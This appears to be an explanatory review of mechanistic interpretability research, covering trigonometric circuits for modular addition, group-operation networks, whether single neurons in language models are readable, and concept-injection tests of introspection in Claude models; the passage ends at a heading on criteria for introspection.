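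The numbers from 0 to P − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the sequence goes round the circle. To add two numbers, you add their angles. A full turn returns to the same point, so the resulting angle gives the remainder when the sum is divided by P.

The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. It then combines them according to the identities for adding angles:

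cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

To score a possible answer c, it uses a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This last step doesn't require multiplying inputs again, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the network can store as weights. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of P, so the correct answer always gets the highest score.

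For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. With k = 1, each step round the circle is 51.4°. The cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for 5. The first two identities give 0.62 and 0.78, which are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the position of 1. The table shows the score of each possible answer for all three frequencies.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
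| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the runners-up. Modulo 113, the lead would be 0.0015, so a little noise could change the result. But each frequency has different runners-up, so adding the scores from several frequencies widens the lead. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

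### How the formula was tested

The first clue was that the weights were periodic. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the weights that represent the 113 numbers into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present, and later parts of the network used five of them. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed an expression with a single frequency.

A network could contain such waves without combining them as the identities require, so the researchers fitted a sum of five terms, one cos(w(a + b − c)) for each frequency, to the network's scores for every answer to every pair. The sum had only five adjustable numbers but explained 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's lowered the test loss (a measure of error) from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

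They also found that removing any of the five frequencies from the scores clearly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, presumably because the rest was noise or left over from memorising. Removing the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five sines and five cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that rates all 113 answers as equally likely.

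These directions came from the network's own output weights and were not trained to produce an effect, unlike the misleading direction in GPT-2. Keeping only these directions preserved the network's performance. Self-repair isn't a concern either, because the network could not compensate when they were removed.

Repeating the same measurements during training showed that the network began to build the trigonometric method after about 1,400 passes, long before it did well on new pairs. Its performance on new pairs improved suddenly when it discarded what it had memorised. The guess that it would memorise was therefore correct only early in training.

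Other kinds of network learn similar methods. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports such a method in a network that reads its input step by step, and confirms by changing weights that the frequencies matter. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the products from the trigonometric identities in a model that receives pictures of two numbers and draws their sum.

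The choice of frequencies is largely arbitrary, according to He, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the one that starts out strongest and best aligned with the neuron's output weights comes to dominate during training.

### The clock and the pizza

The identities require the network to multiply one input by another, which an ordinary layer of neurons can't do directly. Attention can, because it multiplies information from one position by a weight that depends on another. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues fixed the attention weights at a constant and found that the network still learned to add, but apparently by another method. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the clock and the new one the pizza.

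The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. Modulo 7, the midpoint between 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 205.7°. Doubling this gives 411.4°, or 51.4° after a full turn, which is the position of 1. The midpoint between 0 and 1 lies at 25.7°, which also doubles to 51.4°. The midpoints for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, like a cut through a pizza. Doubling an angle needs no multiplication of inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and neurons can easily compute absolute values. The resulting score is

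|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.62 for 3 and 5 but only 0.22 for 0 and 3, which are almost opposite each other. The method is therefore unreliable for nearly opposite numbers and needs other frequencies, at which those numbers are closer together.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping one circle at a time in the network with constant attention. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. With one circle, the network answered only 32.8% of pairs correctly, and it failed at particular differences between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts. By this account the network doesn't use the clock, but the clock formula still fit fairly well because the two formulas share a factor. Fit alone can therefore be misleading about which formula a network uses.

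When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between constant and normal, networks switched fairly abruptly from the pizza method to the clock method. But only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had arranged the numbers in clean circles, and among networks with two to four layers it was 6% to 12%. In some of the others, the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later study. The threshold for a clean circle was strict, so some networks that missed it may have used a messier version of the same method.

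### Whether the two methods differ

He and colleagues show how neurons can produce the required products without attention. In their theoretical version, each neuron adds a wave in a to the same wave in b and squares the result:

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))² = 2 cos²(w(a − b)/2) (1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ))

The shift φ differs from neuron to neuron. Each neuron then adds to the score of c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). If the shifts are spread evenly, the terms that still contain φ cancel, and the average contribution is

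cos²(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first depends on a − b, as in the pizza. When a network uses all the frequencies, the first factor creates smaller false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the right answer scores 1.25, 6 and 3 each score 0.375, and the rest score −0.5. The network still answers correctly, and He and colleagues describe the network as approximating "a flawed indicator function".

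In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that clock and pizza networks do the same thing. They downloaded a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the signals entering its neurons at one frequency. Two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the signals filled a disc, as they do in a pizza network. They then trained hundreds of networks with each kind of attention and found hardly any difference. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

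That conclusion seems too strong, because the clock and pizza networks in the 2023 study behaved differently. In the pizza network, a small change to the representation of *a* affected the scores in almost the same way as the same change to *b* (99% similarity), whereas in the clock network the similarity was 33%. The groups disagree partly about how much two networks must differ before they count as using different algorithms. They agree that the networks place numbers on circles and score answers with waves, so the central finding from the modulo 113 network stands. The dispute is about how the networks get from the circles to the scores.

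The results in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) are probably compatible with the claim that the pizza is universal, though they appear to contradict it. The study varied the training method, and every network that grokked used the trigonometric method without the pizza's pattern. But these networks received a and b side by side, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with such inputs keep the two positions separate instead of adding them, which removes the dependence on a − b. The training method did affect how many neurons took part in the computation, the equivalent of about 154 out of 256 with a standard method and 254 with a modified one.

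### From numbers to card shuffles

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule must be associative, one element (here 0) must leave the others unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 5 form a group under addition modulo 6.

Within this group, {0, 3} is a subgroup, meaning a smaller group. Adding 1 to both members gives {1, 4}, and adding 2 gives {2, 5}. These three sets are the subgroup's cosets. The cosets of two numbers determine the coset of their sum. Since 4 is in {1, 4} and 5 is in {2, 5}, their sum must be in {0, 3}. The even and odd numbers are cosets of another subgroup, and an even number plus an odd one is odd. Only 3 is both odd and in {0, 3}, so 4 + 5 = 3.

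The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, called S₅, in which combining two elements means doing one shuffle after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine such shuffles and proposed one method for all finite groups. It uses a representation ρ, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. The network would score a possible answer c by

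tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the formula from 2023 is a special case. In a network trained on S₅, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and using only that part lowered the test loss by 70%.

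Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and concluded that it uses cosets. Suppose a neuron detects whether two shuffles in a row move the first card to fifth place. The first shuffle moves that card to place m, and the second moves the card in place n to fifth place, so the first card ends up fifth only if m = n. The neuron can give the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtract the value of n from the value of m, which yields zero exactly when the places match. The 24 shuffles that move the first card to fifth place are a coset, and the network lowers the scores of those 24 shuffles when the neuron is active.

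The neurons fitted this description closely. Stander and colleagues compared each neuron with all 156 subgroups of S₅, and most were nearly constant within the cosets of the best-matching subgroup. Searching so many subgroups could produce a weak match by chance, but is unlikely to produce one this good. Interventions also had the expected effects. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 0%, while reversing both signs did not reduce it.

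If the coset account is right, the neurons' activation function discards useful information by setting negative values to zero, because positive and negative differences both mean that the places don't match. As predicted, replacing the function with the absolute value lowered the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, although the network had never been trained that way. Stander and colleagues found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except for the simplest representation, which only records whether a shuffle is odd or even. They argue that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits cosets equally well.

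### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both groups had described the neurons correctly, but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. The representation account did not explain how the network multiplies the matrices. The coset account specified when a neuron should be zero but not what its other values should be, and some choices of those values would give wrong answers.

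Wu and colleagues noticed that the matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors. For the most common representation of S₅, the set has five vectors, one for each card, spaced evenly in four dimensions. Each neuron's weights come from a pair of these vectors. This explains why a neuron follows a single representation and is constant on cosets, since shuffles that move a vector to the same place have the same effect on the neuron. It also explains why the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' results learn this representation more often than another of the same dimension. The other representation needs at least ten vectors, so covering all the pairs takes at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

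To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used each one to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. A program builds an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes. For each pair of inputs, it calculates the right answer's lead in the idealised network and how much the real network could deviate from that lead. If the lead is 10 and the deviation is at most 6, the real network must be right. If the deviation could be 12, the proof fails for that pair, but the network may well still answer correctly.

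Trying all 14,400 pairs would also prove the accuracy without any understanding of the network, so a useful explanation should make the proof faster. The table gives the averages for 100 networks trained on S₅.

| Basis of the proof | Accuracy proved | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Sets of vectors (Wu and colleagues) | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets (Stander and colleagues) | 0% | not given |

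The average was 50.4% because the proof gave nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the others. Many of the networks that got 0% really did deviate from the explanation, for instance because some of the pairs of vectors had no neuron. The test revealed a gap that the researchers had not known about. In the 55% of networks without such visible deviations, the average was 91.7%.

The 0% for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues had to translate an informal account into a program and acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Their stronger objection is that when they repeated the interventions on a network that could not have been using cosets as described, the results went in the same direction. The original intervention results therefore did little to confirm the coset account, though different results could have refuted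 it.

### Approximate cosets

Cosets can't explain the network trained on addition modulo 113, because 113 is prime and the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) therefore use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers at which a wave has similar values. Modulo 66, a wave with frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value at 1, 7 and 13, which belong to the same exact coset. Modulo 67, it repeats every 6.09 numbers, so its values at 1, 7 and 13 are only similar.

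In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and several frequencies together leave only one number, much as two kinds of coset left only 3 in the example modulo 6. This resembles using the Chinese remainder theorem to reconstruct a number from its remainders. The clock and the pizza would then be two ways of carrying out the same strategy.

The account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If m frequencies are chosen at random for addition modulo n, the right answer leads every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ when

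m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this growth in several kinds of network. But one-layer networks without a trainable representation of the numbers learn all the possible frequencies, and the researchers don't know why. Networks trained on addition modulo 66 tended to learn frequencies that give exact cosets, which also supports the account.

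Some of the unification comes from the definition of an approximate coset, though. An approximate coset can be any run of neighbouring points on the circle, and any neuron that follows a wave is active on such a run. The unified account therefore depends mainly on the evidence that neurons follow waves and that a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues only conjecture that it extends to all groups, based partly on the coset circuits of Stander and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues had found to be an incomplete explanation.

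### Addition in language models

Language models are trained on text rather than on modular addition alone, and most of the sums in that text are ordinary ones, with no remainder involved. Yet *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites two studies from 2025, one by Nikankin and colleagues and one by Kantamneni and Tegmark, as evidence that these models also represent numbers on several circles at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the arrangement as a helix, according to *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors. They found that the helix plays a causal role in addition, and that models build the helix for a + b from those for a and b.

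For Llama 3.1 8B, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. If the model scored answers as the small networks do, different periods would help separate the right answer from different wrong ones. The table shows how much higher 85, the right answer to 47 + 38, would score than two wrong answers.

| Period | Lead over 84 | Lead over 75 |
|---|---|---|
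| 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.19 |

The short periods would determine the last digit, and the long periods would determine the tens. A 2024 study summarised in *Close enough?* found a similar division, in which slow waves approximate the size of the answer and fast waves compute remainders.

The trigonometry from the small networks carried over to Llama, but the circles are not the ones those networks might lead one to expect. Llama uses its decimal circles for weekdays, months and hours as well, rather than a circle of seven for weekdays and a circle of twelve for months. To find the month four months after October, it would add 10 and 4 as ordinary numbers, then still have to convert 14 into February.

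It is still unclear how orderly the whole process is. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites a study whose title says that language models solve arithmetic "with a bag of heuristics", which suggests that they use many partial rules instead of one procedure. Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that represent a three-digit number as a single token. Digit circuits and circles with periods of 10 and 100 could be two descriptions of the same thing, but nobody has fitted a formula to a language model's arithmetic as completely as researchers did for the small networks, or used such a formula to prove a minimum accuracy. Successful patches are weaker evidence than a formula or proof of that kind, as the carry feature in Llama showed.

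A correct explanation should also predict a network's mistakes. *Close enough?* cites Štefánik and colleagues, who could predict the accuracy of a model's arithmetic from how closely its representation of the answer followed the expected waves. It also cites Wen and colleagues, who found that errors in adding ten-digit numbers tended to be off by one. They attribute this to noise that pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits.

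## Single neurons that turned out to be readable

Nanda and colleagues could describe most neurons of their addition network with a formula. For larger networks, however, most interpretability researchers came to believe that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. That belief is the prior knowledge that several studies from 2026 contradict.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) denies that the neuron is "a natural unit for human understanding" because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The best-known example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers began to train sparse autoencoders on language models because of this belief. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presented the belief in November 2026.

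### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, the hypothesis behind sparse autoencoders that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, each as a direction. Two neurons can hold three features if the directions are 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the feature's two coordinates and adds the results. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. Setting negative readings to zero removes both errors. But if A and B are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for A and B are both 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore suits features that rarely occur together. If each one is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together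 in about 3 inputs out of 10,000.

Neither neuron here has a meaning of its own. The first neuron's activation rises with feature A and falls with features B and C, and nothing about the three features determines which of them share a neuron.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks that learn such arrangements, and argued that real networks look as the theory predicts. InceptionV1, for example, has more mixed neurons in its later layers, which deal with rarer features such as floppy ears. According to the paper, superposition itself probably carries over to real networks, but it is much less certain that the geometry does.

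Mixed neurons don't prove superposition, though. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls the two related but not the same. Suppose two neurons represent only two features, along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature could have its own neuron. Rotating the axes by 45° would separate the features.

### A BERT neuron with three meanings

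Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how easy it is to misread a neuron. They ran the language model BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten sentences in each that activated a neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

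To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set was random. Some sets came from neurons and others from random directions in the same space.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 33 random directions | 82% | 0% | 18% |
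| 29 random sets | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Neurons were no more readable than random directions, and each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how sentences are arranged in the space. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so those furthest along almost any direction tend to share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the topic changes with the collection.

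However, the "neurons" in this experiment were the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a whole sentence, not the activations inside an MLP, the kind of block that Makelov and colleagues patched in GPT-2. The experiment is a strong warning against naming a neuron after its top examples in one data set, but it is weak evidence about MLP neurons.

### Activations and outputs of an MLP

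The same distinction affected later comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders. An MLP calculates an activation for each neuron, then combines the activations into a smaller set of outputs, which it adds to the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier circuit studies had used these outputs to represent neurons.

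An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron's activation separately, so rotating the activations would change what the network computes. For this reason, researchers call the neurons a privileged basis. No such function acts on each of the MLP's outputs. One active neuron can also change thousands of outputs at once, so a circuit described in terms of outputs may need many parts to represent what one neuron does.

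Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with subject–verb agreement. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to score the neurons and 40 other pairs to test the result. They kept the neurons with the highest scores as the circuit C and set all the others to their average activations. If m is the lead of the right verb form over the wrong one, then

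faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average. In an invented example, the lead is 5 in the whole model, 1 with everything averaged and 4.6 with only the circuit intact, so the faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula but averages the circuit and leaves the rest intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

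When scored with integrated gradients, circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. The gap with autoencoder features disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, a relative of the LRP method from the horse study. Integrated gradients needs several steps and can be noisy in deep models, while RelP needs only one pass because it holds the nonlinear parts of the network, such as the attention weights, constant. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

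The scoring method decides which neurons enter the circuit. A noisy ranking includes useless neurons and omits useful ones, so the circuit has to be larger before it works. The measured size is therefore an upper limit on the number of neurons needed, and the earlier conclusion against neurons was partly an artefact of the attribution method.

The new result is less likely to reflect this kind of error, because Arora and colleagues tested each circuit by intervening on the original model. Their procedure also doesn't find small circuits everywhere, as the result for outputs shows. Matching sparse autoencoders is a less demanding test, because partly random autoencoders came close to trained ones on several measures.

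### From few neurons to readable ones

A small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody understands. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions were especially meaningful. These neurons formed six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening, weakening or reversing the group's activations changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

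These neurons evidently behave as described. But the researchers chose the 23 partly because they were readable, so we can learn little about the other 234 from the experiment. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### An audit of Qwen

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a much broader claim. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. InceptionV1 seemed to store a car feature in unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata called this a misreading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), because no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

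The essay's main figure comes from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and Cammarata could not yet explain 2% to 4%. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in such models multiply two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g) × u

Here g acts as a gate, because SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ) is close to zero when g is strongly negative. With g = −4 and u = 2, the activation is only −0.14. With g = 4, it is 7.9 if u = 2 and −7.9 if u = −2, so the same neuron can push later layers in opposite directions.

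Counting poles separately is reasonable for such neurons, but it means the new claim does not fully contradict the old one. A neuron that does one job when its activation is positive and an unrelated job when it is negative counts as two clean poles, although an earlier researcher might have called the neuron mixed.

The contrast with earlier audits is still large. Cammarata reports that an OpenAI project in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That year, Anthropic's median neuron in a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14. But both the models and the scoring changed between audits, so the older figures may have been accurate for the older models.

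Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to "recursive generalization", in which what a neuron detects branches out during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A training history like this is good evidence that the neuron's meanings are connected. Without one, the explanation is too easy to reach, because a person can find some chain of association between almost any two topics. Judging randomly paired topics the same way would show how often people find such links by chance.

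The work on InceptionV1 is a better test of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements in architecture, keeping the size and training images the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer readable. If rare features had forced the neurons to mix features, they should have stayed mixed after retraining. Across versions that differed 300-fold in size, the smaller networks had general neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. Superposition would predict that unrelated features share neurons in the smaller networks.

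Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

### How many neurons a model needs

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more systematically. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. Some were polysemantic, and a neuron for Colorado had a rare second role for tornadoes.

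Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A language model given the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the comparison with random text made this easy. Even the description "sport" would separate a tennis neuron's passages from most random ones. Predicting the activation at each token is harder. Substituting the predicted values for a disabled neuron's activations repaired 73% of the damage that the test could repair, though only for strong activations.

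The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token when loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three model families that don't use mixture-of-experts, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

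This weakens the hope that a person could follow everything a large model does at one token, but it doesn't refute the claim that single neurons are readable, since a model could use 286,000 readable neurons. The same bloggers found that the router may be part of the reason the neurons look clean. Expert neurons looked selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the bloggers sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons in two models looked almost as selective. They had not yet run this check on the Qwen model, whose router depends less on which token it receives.

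### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of this evidence concerns what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what a neuron contributes. An MLP neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream. To translate w into words, they used the J-lens, a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains, the J-lens relies on nudging the activations at one layer and recording how the final layer responds. Averaging over many texts gives a matrix J. With U as the matrix that turns the final layer into a score for each token, the neuron's effect on the scores is roughly

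U J w

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs look unrelated, and the name doesn't appear in an automatic description of them, but its output is the same. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

That figure measures what neurons add, while the old belief was about which inputs they respond to. A neuron can respond to many unrelated inputs and still add only one concept, as the "John" neuron does. The J-lens also describes effects as tokens, averaged over many contexts, so it might miss a second contribution that has no obvious word or matters only in some contexts.

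Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which supports the older view that facts are spread out. But the neurons involved generally represented related concepts, so a researcher could still read them. In the companion paper *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

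### What stands and what still needs a control

This evidence is strongest against the claim that MLP neurons are too mixed to be worth studying. It has little bearing on superposition in the residual stream, where the components of every layer share a limited number of dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression there but not among the neurons, where interference would create too much noise. This is an argument about what networks are likely to learn, not a measurement, but it fits the results of Arora and colleagues.

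Researchers have tested the new claims with some of the controls that the old ones lacked. Tigges and colleagues included baselines with random directions, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done. The interventions on agreement circuits don't need a comparison with random weights, because a random network has no preference for the right verb, so there is nothing for a circuit to preserve.

The 90% estimate needs to be compared with a random network, because single neurons there might get good descriptions just by responding to particular words, as autoencoder features did. Auditing a randomised copy of Qwen in the same way would show how many poles seem to have one main job before the model has learned anything. The estimate also needs independent judges, and at the end of November 2026 inneratom-ai was still planning a labelling study to test it.

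The choice of texts is another open problem. The blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which documents Goodfire used and proposes repeating the tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Neuron 221 in BERT would have looked like a detector of questions about songs if Bolukbasi and colleagues had examined only the Quora data.

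## Language models that report concepts injected into them

Researchers would need to audit neurons less if language models could accurately describe their own activations. There is good reason to doubt that they can. Their training text is full of people describing thoughts and feelings, so a model can produce similar descriptions whether or not they match anything inside it. Models also misdescribe how they do calculations. Researchers therefore usually assume that a model's statements about its inner states are imitation or invention.

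Conversation alone can't test this assumption, because nobody knows the right answer. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this problem by adding a known concept to a model's activations and asking the model whether it detected anything. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models used in the experiment.

### How concept injection works

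To find a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, just before the reply. Subtracting the average for 100 other words leaves what is particular to bread:

v = a(bread) − average a(other words)

In the test, Lindsey added this vector to the residual stream h at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

The strength α was 1, 2, 4 or 8. Suppose a model had only two activations, bread gave (3, 1) and the average was (1, 1). Then v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0), and injecting it at a strength of 2 would change a state of (0, 4) to (0, 4) + 2(2, 0) = (4, 4).

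The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and would do so in half the trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The injection started just before this question and continued while the model wrote its answer.

Another language model graded the answers. An answer was successful if it was coherent and claimed an injection before naming the right concept. This order mattered because a model that has just written "bread" for no reason could infer from its own text that something is wrong.

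### Results for Claude

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting, which was a layer two thirds of the way through the model and a strength of 2 or 4. With 50 trials per setting, a result of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%. The 20% figure is probably slightly too high, because Lindsey picked the best of many settings. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one, so their false-positive rate is probably below 3%.

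In one example, Lindsey made a vector from text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It also called the thought overly intense, which Lindsey thinks may be an embellishment.

A model injected with the bread vector might claim to detect an injection only because the claim lets it mention bread. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected no injection. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. But when the prompt didn't mention injections and only asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", just two of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected one.

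Lindsey also tested a situation that models encounter more often, by writing an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asking whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident, but did so less often if Lindsey had injected the bread vector into its activations before the word appeared. Injecting the vector afterwards did not have a similar effect, so the answer seems to depend on what the model had represented before the word. The most effective layer for injection was only slightly past the middle, which suggests a different mechanism from the one that detects injected thoughts.

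### Four criteria for introspection

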